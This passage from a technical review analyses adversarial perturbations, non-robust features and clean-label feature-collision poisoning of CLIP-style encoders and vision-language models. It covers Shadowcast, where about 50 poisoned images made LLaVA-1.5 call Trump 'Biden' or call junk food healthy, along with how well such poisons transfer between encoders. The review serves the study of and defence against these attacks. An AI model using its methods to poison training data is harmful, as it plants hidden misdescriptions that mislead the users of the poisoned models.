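Tao and colleagues' theory uses a variant of the task from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which has one strong input and many weak ones. Suppose the weak inputs have a mean of 0.03 for the positive class, and adversarial training guards against changes of up to 0.06. The worst such change turns the mean into −0.03, so the best robust classifier ignores the weak inputs. If an attacker adds 0.06 to each weak input in the training data, in the direction of the correct class, the mean becomes 0.09. The worst change then brings it back to 0.03, the mean in clean data,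 so adversarial training gives the weak inputs the same relative weights as ordinary training on clean data would. Guarding against changes of up to 0.09 would restore the robust classifier in this task, and they proved that guarding against changes twice as large as the attacker's is enough in general.

The opposite perturbation, away from the correct class, is harmless in this theory. It shifts the mean of the weak inputs to −0.03 in the training data. A change of 0.06 can still reverse that mean, so the best robust classifier again gives these inputs no weight.

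On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues perturbed the whole training set by up to 8/255 and then used adversarial training with the same budget. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 50.6% to 37.6%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. The rise suggests that the model relied more on brittle, predictive patterns, since relying more on meaningless quirks would not be expected to improve accuracy on unperturbed images.

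Better training may therefore not fully remove collisions, because adversarial training with a given budget protects less if the training data exaggerate the brittle patterns. The larger budget that worked best, 14/255, raised accuracy under attack to 52.9%, but accuracy on unperturbed images dropped to 80.0%. The threat is limited in practice, because the perturbations did no measurable harm when 80% of the images were clean.

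### Noise with no natural meaning

Low accuracy after poisoning is not in itself evidence for non-robust features. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) produced nearly the same collapse in accuracy with noise generated without using any photographs.

They began with the perturbations from several published methods for making a dataset useless to train on, including that of Fowl and colleagues. A linear classifier given only the perturbations could fit 91.5% to 100% of the labels. The same kind of classifier reached 49.9% on the CIFAR-10 images. So the perturbations contained at least one very simple clue to the label.

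To test whether such a clue is enough, Yu and colleagues assigned each class a random coarse pattern of square patches, varied it from image to image, and added it at a typical size of 6/255 per pixel value. A ResNet-18 trained on the result scored 13.54% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, down from 94.69%. On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 11.0%. The patches act as a shortcut, a clue that works on the training data but not elsewhere. The network learns to classify images by their patches instead of their objects, and ordinary test images have no patches.

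This weakens any argument based on the size of the drop in accuracy. However, the two kinds of poison should produce different errors. A random patch pattern added to pictures of dogs is unrelated to real cats, so it should not teach a network to label cats as dogs. The network's accuracy should fall to about chance, as it did. Fowl and colleagues' networks scored below chance because they were systematically wrong. Random patches also could not teach a network to recognize ordinary cats from pictures of airplanes.

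The linear fit doesn't establish what Fowl and colleagues' perturbations consist of. A pattern that a linear classifier can detect may be arbitrary, or it may equally be a faint one shared by images of real cats. The perturbations could contain both kinds, and the network could learn from both.

The patches are useless for a collision poison. They work because the network learns to respond to them during training, and a frozen encoder cannot learn. There is also no reason they would move a lighthouse's embedding toward those of windmills.

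### Two kinds of collision and three kinds of victim

Whether a poison needs a real windmill pattern depends on how the victim uses the encoder. If the victim keeps the attacker's encoder frozen, a collision that exploits bugs in that encoder should work as well as any other.

For the poison to work on a different encoder, that encoder must respond to something in the perturbation as it does to windmills. An encoder that the victim trains from scratch on the poisons could also learn to respond to the perturbation.

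| What the collision relies on | Same encoder, frozen | Different encoder, frozen | Encoder trained on the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug | Works. **Inference:** later layers receive only the embedding | Fails. **Inference** from Nakkiran's label attacks, of which 0.8% transferred | Fails. **Inference** by renaming his results: 2.5% shifted labels, 75.9% correct |
| A shared feature | Works. **Experiment:** Shafahi and colleagues, Xu and colleagues | Works in part. **Experiment:** *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Xu and colleagues | Works if nearly all images are perturbed. **Experiment:** Fowl and colleagues |

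The experiments in the lower row used whatever perturbations the search found, without sorting them into bugs and features. This hardly matters in the first column. In the other two, success suggests that shared features were present, but the experiments did not measure this. The upper row has no direct test because Nakkiran's perturbations changed a label rather than matching an embedding.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* tested whether feature collision could make a network classify one frog image as a ship. The attack used five poisoned ship images, which had to match the frog's features in 18 networks at once. The victims were separately trained networks that learned only a new last layer from the poisons. Even with a perturbation budget of about 25/255, three times the usual one, plain feature collision succeeded at most half the time on any victim. Closeness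 in one network's embedding space does not guarantee closeness in another's, and an attacker can't match the features of every network.

The same search often made the target visible. Among poisons meant to hide a fish in pictures of hooks, one showed the fish's tail and another showed almost a whole fish. The paper attributes this to the number of constraints the search had to satisfy. It also suggests that the features many encoders share for a particular fish are partly ones a person would recognize, not only faint patterns.

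The right-hand column covers two situations. Fowl and colleagues trained new networks from scratch, while Shafahi and colleagues continued training the network they had used to make the poison. When they froze every layer but the last, the boundary between the classes rotated by 23 degrees on average to put the poison on the side of its label. When they trained all layers, the boundary hardly moved, because the poison's embedding moved instead.

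Shafahi and colleagues describe this as training correcting the imperfections the poison had exploited. The result doesn't prove that the poison exploited a bug, though their description suggests it. A network could separate a poisoned frog from its airplane target by giving more weight to the visible frog, even if the hidden pattern was common among airplanes, and with a single poison there is little to prevent that.

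### From a few target images to a concept

A collision matches particular photographs, but the poisoned model may also misdescribe photographs of the hidden concept that the attacker never used. Xu and colleagues made their poisons from 200 images of each hidden concept and tested the trained model on 200 others. With 50 poisons among 3,500 ordinary training examples and a frozen encoder, the model identified new photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95% of the time. It mistook a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time.

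Clustered embeddings would explain this. Suppose all embeddings have length one, any two windmills have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a windmill and a teapot have a similarity of 0.2. Suppose too that k poisons collide perfectly with k different windmills, whose embeddings are z₁ to z_k. The simplest model of what follows is a linear score for "lighthouse", w·z. If all the poisons start with about the same score, the first training step adds a multiple of their average embedding to w. The score of any image with embedding z then rises in proportion to

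(1/k) · Σ_i z_i·z.

With one poison, this is 1 for the windmill that it matches, 0.6 for every other windmill and 0.2 for a teapot. With 50 poisons, it is (1 + 49 × 0.6)/50 = 0.608 for each windmill they match, still 0.6 for windmills the attacker never used and still 0.2 for teapots. The targets and the unseen windmills now have almost the same value because averaging removes the peculiarities of individual photographs and keeps what they share.

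With a frozen encoder, then, a model can generalize from a few photographs to the concept of a windmill because the encoder places photographs of real windmills near each other. The perturbation only has to move an image's embedding into that cluster, which it could do through a bug, without containing a pattern common to windmills. CLIP's loss encourages such clusters by pulling photographs with similar captions toward similar text embeddings. This is less simple for the patch grids that vision-language models use, because two windmills in different parts of the frame may have quite different grids. The language model then has to generalize across positions, as it must with any photograph.

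An imperfect collision weakens the effect. If a poison stops on the straight line between lighthouse and windmill with a residual distance of 0.3, the figure for unseen windmills falls from 0.6 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. This assumes that lighthouses resemble windmills as little as teapots do.

Correctly labeled windmills also weaken the poison's effect, since each one lowers the score by about as much as a perfect poison raises it. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers, the training set contained a single poison and hundreds of correctly labeled images of the target's class. The poison changed the label of its target but of almost no other test image. Xu and colleagues used a general collection of image descriptions for training, which probably included few pictures of the concepts they attacked. That would help explain why 50 poisons were enough.

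With a different encoder, clustering helps an attacker only if that encoder also places the poisons among the windmills, because poisons placed among the lighthouses are just lighthouse photographs with accurate texts.

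## 2021 to 2026: whether non-robust features are real features or shortcuts

Ilyas and colleagues found that perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, but they did not establish what those patterns are. The answer affects whether a poison is likely to work on an unfamiliar encoder. If the faint windmill pattern in a lighthouse photograph is part of something people would recognize, such as the edge of a blade, then most encoders that can recognize windmills might respond to it. If the pattern is useful only under one training method, an encoder trained another way may not respond to it.

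### Fragments of recognizable patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon distinguished three types of feature in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). Type A features are robust and respond to patterns that people can interpret, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are brittle and respond to small parts of those patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Type C features are also brittle, but respond to dataset artifacts unrelated to any recognizable pattern. Springer and colleagues hypothesized that many brittle features in ordinary networks are type B.

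To test this, Springer and colleagues took classifiers trained on Ilyas and colleagues' random-label and deterministic-label datasets, which should have taught them only brittle features. They tested these classifiers on images in which only robust features should predict the label, made by using an adversarially trained network as a filter, as in the robust dataset. A classifier with only type C features should do no better than chance on these images.

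The table gives the accuracies. The last three columns differ in the length of perturbation that the adversarially trained network had learned to withstand.

| Classifier's training set | Test images | Unaltered | Length 1/16 | Length 1/4 | Length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-label | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 23.3% | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| Deterministic-label | CIFAR-10 | 21.9% | 11.1% | 12.8% | 13.2% |
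| Random-label | ImageNet-9 | 49.2% | 24.3% | 24.6% | 31.4% |
| Deterministic-label | ImageNet-9 | 38.3% | 23.2% | 21.8% | 23.7% |

Chance accuracy is 10% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-9, a set of small pictures in nine broad classes, it is about 11% if the classes are equally common. The deterministic-label rows are the stricter test, because leaked robust features could only lower those scores. They beat chance by only one to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 but by more than ten on ImageNet-9. So type B features seem to exist, though the experiment doesn't establish that they outnumber type C. This conclusion also depends on the adversarially trained network having kept brittle patterns out of the test images. That is doubtful for a network that withstands only tiny perturbations, so the last column is the most convincing.

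A dog has many small parts that identify it, and two networks may learn different ones, which would explain why transfer between networks is partial. Springer and colleagues reasoned that a slightly robust network relies on patterns that more networks share. In line with this, an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the test images made with another ordinary network and 79.9% of those made with a network that withstands perturbations of length 1/16. Adversarial examples aimed at a particular class rarely worked on other architectures when they came from an ordinary network, but worked much more often when they came from a slightly robust one. Their perturbations were fairly large, with a length of up to 2, or about 9/255 per value if spread evenly.

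In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested a stronger claim, that all robust networks trained for the same task are highly similar. They found that the representations of ImageNet networks became more alike as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this trend appeared in only one of their four measures for ordinary images. The networks' predictions on ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased.

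In one test, Klabunde and colleagues made what are in effect collisions. They changed a picture until one network represented it like a picture from another class, then compared that network's prediction with a second network's. The predictions agreed more often when both networks were more robust. However, the pictures made with ordinary networks looked almost unchanged, while those made with robust networks visibly contained parts of the target, such as a fish's fins. A person could therefore notice the collisions that networks shared most.

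Kim, Lee and Ro (2021), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, searched networks for brittle features that people can interpret. They added noise to the units of a late layer and called a unit non-robust if a little noise was enough to change the prediction. Images generated to show what the non-robust units respond to resembled the class that the network wrongly chose for an adversarial example. This supports the idea of type B features, but most of the networks had undergone adversarial training. The sorting also seems to have used the correct labels, since one network's robust units alone classified 99.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 79.7% for the whole network.

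### Brittle patterns that mislead

If brittle features are real features, they should help more often than they hurt on unperturbed photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 2,140. Brittle patterns may have misled the ordinary network on the second group, which is about 4% of all the images.

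Removing fine detail from these 2,140 images led the ordinary network to classify 31.8% of them correctly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose images the network got wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy on them. Cropping 2% from the edges similarly changed which images were in the group, removing 738 and adding 873.

A more informative experiment combined the fine detail of a misclassified image with the coarse structure of a correctly classified one. The network gave the combined image the misclassified image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The misleading detail evidently depended on its surroundings, which fits type B features better than artifacts that would work in any image. A poison's perturbation is different because a search tailors it to the visible photograph.

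The images that misled the networks also varied by architecture. For most pairs of architectures, less than 15% of the images that misled either one misled both. If different networks relied on exactly the same brittle patterns, we would expect the same images to mislead them more often.

### Features that other training methods miss

Li and colleagues proposed that a real feature should help a model regardless of how the model is trained. They argued that predicting a label is not enough, because even a meaningless mark can do that if it always appears with the same label.

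They built robust and non-robust datasets from supervised networks, much as Ilyas and colleagues had, and trained new encoders on them with four methods. One was ordinary supervised training. The other three, which use no labels, were SimCLR (a contrastive method), masked image modeling (which fills in hidden parts of an image) and a diffusion model (which removes noise from images). They then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its embeddings using the labels of the same dataset, and tested it on ordinary images.

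For a feature g, a dataset D and a training method T, they define relative usefulness as

RU(g, D, T) = U(g, D, T) / U(D, T).

U(g, D, T) is the test accuracy when the training images contain only the feature g, and U(D, T) is the accuracy when they are the original images. The score is the first divided by the second, because some methods are less accurate than others even with ordinary images. A score of 1 means that the feature alone is as useful for training as the complete images.

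| Dataset and features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked images | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues call a feature's lowest score across the methods its cross-paradigm usefulness. For non-robust features, this is 0.307 on CIFAR-10 and should be 0.074 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, although they list it as 0.134. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. This is a narrower sense of "shortcut" than in the work on random patches, which were useless on ordinary test images. Non-robust features do help on such images, but mainly for models trained in the same way.

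The features were still somewhat useful to SimCLR. If its accuracy after training on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was about 78.5%, as in a related experiment, then a score of 0.433 corresponds to about 34% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

The same gap appeared when the non-robust features came from a contrastive encoder. Another contrastive encoder, trained on images that the first was used to make from random noise, correctly classified 60.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but a supervised network trained on the same images reached only 18.7%. So contrastive training produces brittle features that other contrastive encoders can learn. Features from masked image modeling were an exception to the pattern, since they were almost as useful to a contrastive encoder (21.7%) as to another masked one (22.2%).

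The design of the datasets may explain part of the gap in the main experiment. Li and colleagues let the robust images change without limit, so those images could look like the class in their label. They limited the perturbations in the non-robust images to a length of 0.5, so those images still showed an unrelated object with a faint pattern added. A supervised network can learn from the labels that the pattern matters more than the object. SimCLR trains its encoder without labels and learns to ignore the differences between altered copies of an image, which could erase a faint pattern. A low score therefore shows that SimCLR failed to preserve the pattern, not that the pattern is absent from ordinary photographs of the class.

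### Attacks across training methods

Li and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples carry over between training methods. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, with a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a classifier was 78.5% without an attack, and its accuracy under attack depended on what the attack tried to change:

| What the attack maximizes | Accuracy |
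|---|---|
| SimCLR's loss, with its usual image alterations and extra output layers | 70.3% |
| SimCLR's loss alone | 59.8% |
| Distance between the original and perturbed embeddings | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

The third attack has the same objective as the search needed for the displacement ratio. The classifier was still right on a third of the images, so a search can push embeddings far from their starting points without moving them all into another class. But these figures compare attack objectives and provide little evidence about whether two encoders share features.

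A second comparison kept the classification loss and changed the encoder. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when both methods used a ResNet. Li and colleagues present the results as a shaded grid, without exact percentages. They conclude that the training method matters much more than the architecture. This conclusion has been influential, and *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) cites their work as a challenge to extending the feature account beyond supervised learning.

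Other evidence is mixed. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures and found that changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the starting weights or training settings. Changing the weights or settings is a smaller change than removing the labels, so the two results may be compatible. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measured how far networks ignore the same changes to an image. Two ResNets ignored fewer of the same changes when one had ordinary training and the other adversarial training.

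### Why robust datasets fall short

Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on their robust dataset produced a partly robust classifier. Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack and first reported only 3.7% accuracy under attacks of length 0.5. A revision of their paper raised the figure to 18.9%, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured with PGD. Accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether training includes random flips and crops, which raised it from 8.2% to 19.5% in one comparison. The original result therefore largely holds under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, at least for supervised training.

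Training on a robust dataset didn't make the other methods robust. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 0.2% for a contrastive encoder and 2.7% for a masked one, about the same as after training on ordinary images. Li and colleagues inferred that robust features in the data may not be enough for robustness and that some of the vulnerability comes from the model.

Crawford and colleagues gave a different explanation for the shortfall. In their replication, a supervised model trained on the robust dataset classified 2.0% of images correctly under a PGD attack of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Attacks that exploit bugs in one model should fool only that model. Only 6.4% of the successful attacks left the average output of similar models nearly unchanged, so most used features that the models share.

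Crawford and colleagues then used the new model to make another dataset in the same way. As in a non-robust dataset, its pictures looked like their starting images rather than the classes in their labels, so the model had evidently learned brittle features from supposedly robust data. They explain this with the entanglement that Springer and colleagues described. If a robust pattern is made up of brittle parts, a picture of the pattern also contains those parts, and ordinary training can use them. If so, filtering a CLIP-style encoder's training images would be a poor defense against collisions, because a clear photograph of a windmill still contains the small details that a perturbation can imitate.

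### Weak features that are everywhere

Entanglement leaves open why ordinary training would favor the parts when it could learn the whole. Li and Li studied this with artificial images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature u and a non-robust feature v, which are vectors at right angles. A patch contains one or the other, plus noise:

αu + noise, in a few patches
βv + noise, in all the other patches.

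The strength α is much larger than β, so the robust feature u stands out where it occurs, like a cat's ear. The non-robust feature v is about as faint as the noise but occurs in most patches, like a texture. An attacker's budget is large enough to replace v but too small to hide u.

The network applies the same filters to every patch and adds up the responses. For weak inputs, a filter's response is proportional to the cube of its input. Let A be a filter's weight on u and B its weight on v. Early in training, each step increases them by amounts proportional to

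A² · Σα³ for the robust feature, and
B² · Σβ³ for the non-robust one,

where each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. Li and Li assume that the non-robust feature is common enough to make the second sum much larger.

In the simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, and 15 patches have a non-robust feature of strength 1. The sums of the cubed strengths are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature. This modest advantage compounds because each feature's weight grows faster as it gets larger. If the robust weight A and the non-robust weight B start at the same small value and these rates hold, A will have grown only by a factor of about 2.1 when B shoots up. The network then classifies its training images correctly, so the loss is close to zero and neither weight changes much.

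If responses instead grew with the fourth power of the input, the sums would be 16 and 15, and the robust feature would grow slightly faster.

The main theorem is that, with high probability, a network after ordinary training classifies nearly all new images correctly and can do so from the non-robust features alone. It also misclassifies nearly every image after a perturbation that replaces v with the non-robust feature of another class. The perturbation doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it should fool any network trained this way, which would account for transfer.

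On this account, a collision poison is an image such as a lighthouse photograph that keeps its visible features but has the faint texture of a windmill. An encoder that had hardly learned the visible features would give it nearly the same embedding as a windmill photograph.

Li and Li proved that a network using only robust features could also reach almost zero loss, so non-robust features are not necessary for accuracy in their theory, unlike in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary training doesn't find such a network because non-robust features are faster to learn. Adversarial training starts in the same way, but once the non-robust weights are large enough to exploit, the attacks stop them from growing, while the robust weights continue to grow. In the simulation, this change came after about 150 of 1,000 passes through the data.

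Li and Li also tested real images of digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects. Ordinary networks learned to classify images with non-robust features better than images with robust ones. But an ordinary network had produced the non-robust images, which gave other ordinary networks an advantage. Their theory covers only two-layer networks. It also puts the two kinds of feature in separate patches and at right angles, which excludes type B features and the overlap between features that the superposition account depends on.

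### CLIP and the role of captions

SimCLR is a poor stand-in for CLIP, though both are contrastive. SimCLR uses no text and brings together the embeddings of two altered copies of the same image. CLIP matches images with captions, so a faint pattern shared by many photographs of windmills can help it, just as it can help a supervised classifier predict the label "windmill". CLIP's training also altered images only by cropping them, which put less pressure on the encoder to ignore fine patterns than SimCLR's did. CLIP is closer to supervised training in both respects, so SimCLR's low scores don't settle whether CLIP shares brittle features with classifiers.

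If brittle features are shortcuts tied to a training method, collisions should carry over better among CLIP-style encoders than from CLIP to encoders trained without captions. That limit would do little to protect vision-language models, because so many of their encoders descend from CLIP. If brittle features are mostly parts of recognizable patterns, the training method should matter less, and a collision could carry over to any encoder that uses the same parts. On Li and Li's theory, how well collisions carry over would depend heavily on the training images, because networks first learn the features that occur in the most patches.

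Good transfer among CLIP-style encoders would not confirm the shortcut account, because these encoders often have similar architectures and training images as well as a similar loss. A cleaner test would be to train several encoders with the same architecture on the same photographs, some with captions and some without, and compare how well collisions transfer within and between the two groups.

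## 2021 to 2026: how easily CLIP-style encoders collide

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, many trained on small images in ten classes. CLIP-style encoders are larger and learn from captions, and a poison also has to affect the language model that receives their output. The main test on a complete vision-language model is Shadowcast, the 2024 attack by Xu and colleagues.

### Shadowcast

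The victim was LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,500 images with detailed descriptions, kept its CLIP encoder frozen, and added up to 200 poisons with a budget of 8/255. For each poison they paired a photograph of the visible concept at random with one of the hidden concept. They tried four pairs:

| Visible concept, which the text describes | Hidden concept, which the model learns to misdescribe |
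|---|---|
| Joe Biden | Donald Trump |
| Low-fuel light | Check-engine light |
| Healthy food | Hamburger and fries |
| Children doing physical activities | Children playing video games |

In the first two tasks the model has to give a wrong name, and in the other two a wrong judgment, such as that a hamburger is healthy. On the naming tasks, 30 poisons, less than 1% of the training data, were enough for a success rate above 60%, and about 50 were needed for the rates of more than 95% and 80% mentioned earlier. The attack also worked on the judgment tasks, though a model trained only on clean data already called video games good for physical health in about half of the test images. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on two general benchmarks.

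These are success rates, not distances, so they are indirect evidence about collisions. These pairs were probably also easier than hiding a windmill in a lighthouse would be. Trump and Biden are both politicians who often appear in suits, and the two lights are both dashboard symbols, so the embeddings within each pair should start close together.

The experiments also lack a control in which the same texts accompany unperturbed photographs. Fifty descriptions that mention Joe Biden might alone make a model more likely to name him when it sees a man in a suit. The texts can't be the whole explanation, because success depended on which encoder the perturbations came from. But the missing control makes the transfer results harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues made the poisons with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, two vision-language models with other encoders, success on LLaVA-1.5 was lower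 but still rose with the number of poisons, and some of that rise could come from the texts. The one exception counts against this, because with poisons from MiniGPT-v2, more texts about healthy food did not steadily raise success on hamburgers.

The poisons also worked in all four tasks when LLaVA-1.5 trained on randomly resized and cropped images, and in three of the four when it trained only on JPEG-compressed images. In Crawford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, similar changes undid most of the perturbations that fooled only one model, but few ordinary ones. So the Shadowcast perturbations seem to contain something sturdier than the most fragile bugs.

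Xu and colleagues only suggest adversarial transferability as the reason for the transfer, and they did not test whether the perturbations contain non-robust features.

### How close the embeddings come

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, directly measured how closely a perturbed photograph's embedding could match that of a target text, instead of a target photograph. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which extend CLIP to sound and other inputs. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they picked a label at random and searched for a perturbation that would bring the photograph's embedding close to that of the text "A photo of a" followed by the label.

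The table gives the average cosine similarities. The residual distances follow from them if embeddings have length one.

| Image | ImageBind similarity | ImageBind residual | AudioCLIP similarity | AudioCLIP residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, wrong label | 0.09 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 |
| Perturbed, 1/255 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Perturbed, 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Perturbed, 8/255 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
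| Perturbed, 16/255 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Perturbed, 32/255 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Unperturbed, right label | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.96 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that a photograph that fits the text is still far from it. This is because CLIP's loss only requires an image to be closer to its own caption than to the others, and images and texts end up in separate regions of the embedding space. A perturbation of one brightness level per pixel value already brings an unrelated photograph closer to the text than a true example is. At 8/255, the perturbed image's embedding is unlike that of any ordinary photograph. This makes for a strong attack on systems that compare images with texts, but a poison needs an embedding that a photograph of the hidden concept might have.

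Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried both kinds of target. They took 50,000 ImageNet photographs, chose a random caption for each, and had an image generator draw the caption. Then they perturbed the photograph within 8/255 to match either the drawing or the caption itself. Their measure was similarity to the caption:

| Encoder | Original photograph | Drawing of the caption | Perturbed to match the drawing | Perturbed to match the caption |
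|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.094 | 0.261 | 0.239 | 0.576 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 0.142 | 0.313 | 0.302 | 0.570 |
| BLIP | 0.138 | 0.286 | 0.277 | 0.679 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.037 | 0.302 | 0.294 | 0.502 |
| ALBEF | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 0.451 |

On this measure, a photograph perturbed to match the drawing closed 87% of the gap for one CLIP encoder and 94% for the other. This is weaker evidence of a collision than a residual distance of 0.13 or 0.06 would be, because two embeddings can be equally similar to one caption while differing in most other respects.

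*Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) is a closer parallel to a poison because it matched one photograph's embedding to another's. Its main encoder was the image half of ImageBind, a CLIP model that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,024 numbers. Salman et al. made the embeddings of unrelated photographs nearly identical with pixel changes so faint that they multiplied them by 50 to display them. But they set no limit on the size of the pixel changes, gave examples instead of average distances, and did not test transfer.

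In *Unaligning Everything* (2024), Salman, Shams and Liu, from the same group, made ImageBind assign the intended text to every photograph they tried. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any pixel value in an image averaged 0.09 (about 23/255) for texts of one token (a word or piece of a word), 0.07 (about 18/255) for two tokens and 0.03 (about 8/255) for three. Many of the images would therefore have exceeded Shadowcast's limit at a few pixels, although most values hardly changed. The reported overall lengths of the perturbations, 0.47 to 0.98, look too low, because an image-quality score in the same paper implies a length of about 2.7. Even that is an average change of less than 2/255 per value.

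Zhang and colleagues' figures also allow a lower bound on the displacement ratio. In ImageBind, a budget of 8/255 reduced the distance between image and text from 1.35 to 0.39, so the image's embedding must itself have moved by at least

1.35 − 0.39 = 0.96.

Two random images are at most about 1.41 apart on average, because the average cosine similarity within a collection of embeddings can't be much below zero. The displacement ratio is therefore at least 0.96/1.41 = 0.68. With a budget of 1/255, it is at least 0.30. The true values are probably higher, because the search targeted a particular text rather than the greatest distance.

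*Corrupted but Correct* reports that a search for a coconut in the visual encoder of Qwen2.5-VL failed on most photographs. The search's threshold and length differ too much from those in the CLIP experiments for this result to show that the newer encoder is harder to attack.

### Transfer between encoders

Zhang and colleagues' collisions transferred between closely related encoders but almost never to others. ImageBind was built from a CLIP model with a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. AudioCLIP was built from one with a ResNet, which slides small filters over the image. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, between 88% and 100% of the perturbed images got the intended label from a second encoder in the same family, compared with at most 1% from an encoder in the other family.

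Even the high numbers need careful interpretation, because two encoders that share most of their weights should have the same bugs. The successful transfers were to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP that stayed closer to the original CLIP, and the perturbations no longer worked once the encoder had been fully fine-tuned on audio and video data.

Zhang and colleagues also optimized a single perturbation against both a ViT and a ResNet, with success rates of 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. This shows that one image can collide in both families, but the perturbation may contain two unrelated patterns, one for each encoder, rather than a feature the families share. A better test is to use an encoder related to neither. When the group tried perturbations from open encoders on Titan, a proprietary encoder from Amazon, 3% worked without further adjustment.

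A picture seems to be a better target than a text. Zhao and colleagues fed their perturbed images to other vision-language models and measured how similar the answers were to the intended caption. In MiniGPT-4, the score rose from 0.417 to 0.443 for images perturbed to match the caption and to 0.522 for images perturbed to match the drawing. They suggest that a search aimed directly at the text overfits to the encoder it uses. This fits the table above, where the perturbed images matched the text far more closely than any real picture does. A search aimed at the embedding of an actual picture should rely less on directions that pictures never use.

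In LLaVA, though, even the drawings barely raised the score, from 0.388 to 0.400. This seems to conflict with Shadowcast, in which poisons made with other models did affect LLaVA-1.5. But Zhao and colleagues needed an already trained language model to describe the target from a single image, whereas a poison only needs to shift the embedding slightly toward the hidden concept, since fine-tuning on dozens of such images can build on the shift. Without a control using unperturbed photographs, a less interesting explanation also remains possible.

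Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, give the broadest evidence that CLIP-style encoders share weaknesses. They added a single perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, unchanged to every image and tested it on nine encoders not used to compute it, including a SigLIP model. On average over eight datasets, the encoders lost 48.4% of their accuracy when the perturbation was computed from one encoder, 69.2% with 16 and 75.6% with 64. The perturbation also lowered caption scores on a standard set of photographs, by 29.6% for LLaVA and 64.1% for BLIP-2.

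Because the perturbation is the same for every image, it cannot depend on quirks in how an encoder handles one particular photograph. But these figures count any wrong answer as a success, whereas a poison must make the encoder represent a chosen concept. Huang and colleagues also made perturbations that steer vision-language models toward a chosen description, so some targeted transfer is possible, at least when the perturbation is trained on many encoders.

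Comparable measurements for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, two encoders from 2025, are hard to find, but *X-Transfer Attacks* suggests that replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's did not remove the shared weakness.

### Why CLIP might collide so easily

One proposed reason, in line with the feature account, is that CLIP's loss rewards any cue that helps match an image with its caption. Huang and colleagues found some support for this in how their perturbations looked. Perturbations from encoders trained on satellite and aerial images resembled those images, while changing the photographs used to compute a perturbation made little difference to its appearance, so the pattern evidently depended on what the encoder had learned from its training data.

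Collisions also occur in encoders trained without captions. Salman and colleagues produced them in BEiT, Swin, ViTMAE and other such vision transformers. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) also suggests this. It reports that, of five encoders given the same 15 perturbed images, DINOv2, which learned from images alone, had the largest average shift in patch features. The comparison is rough, since DINOv2 also divides the image into a finer grid and a large shift need not lead toward any concept.

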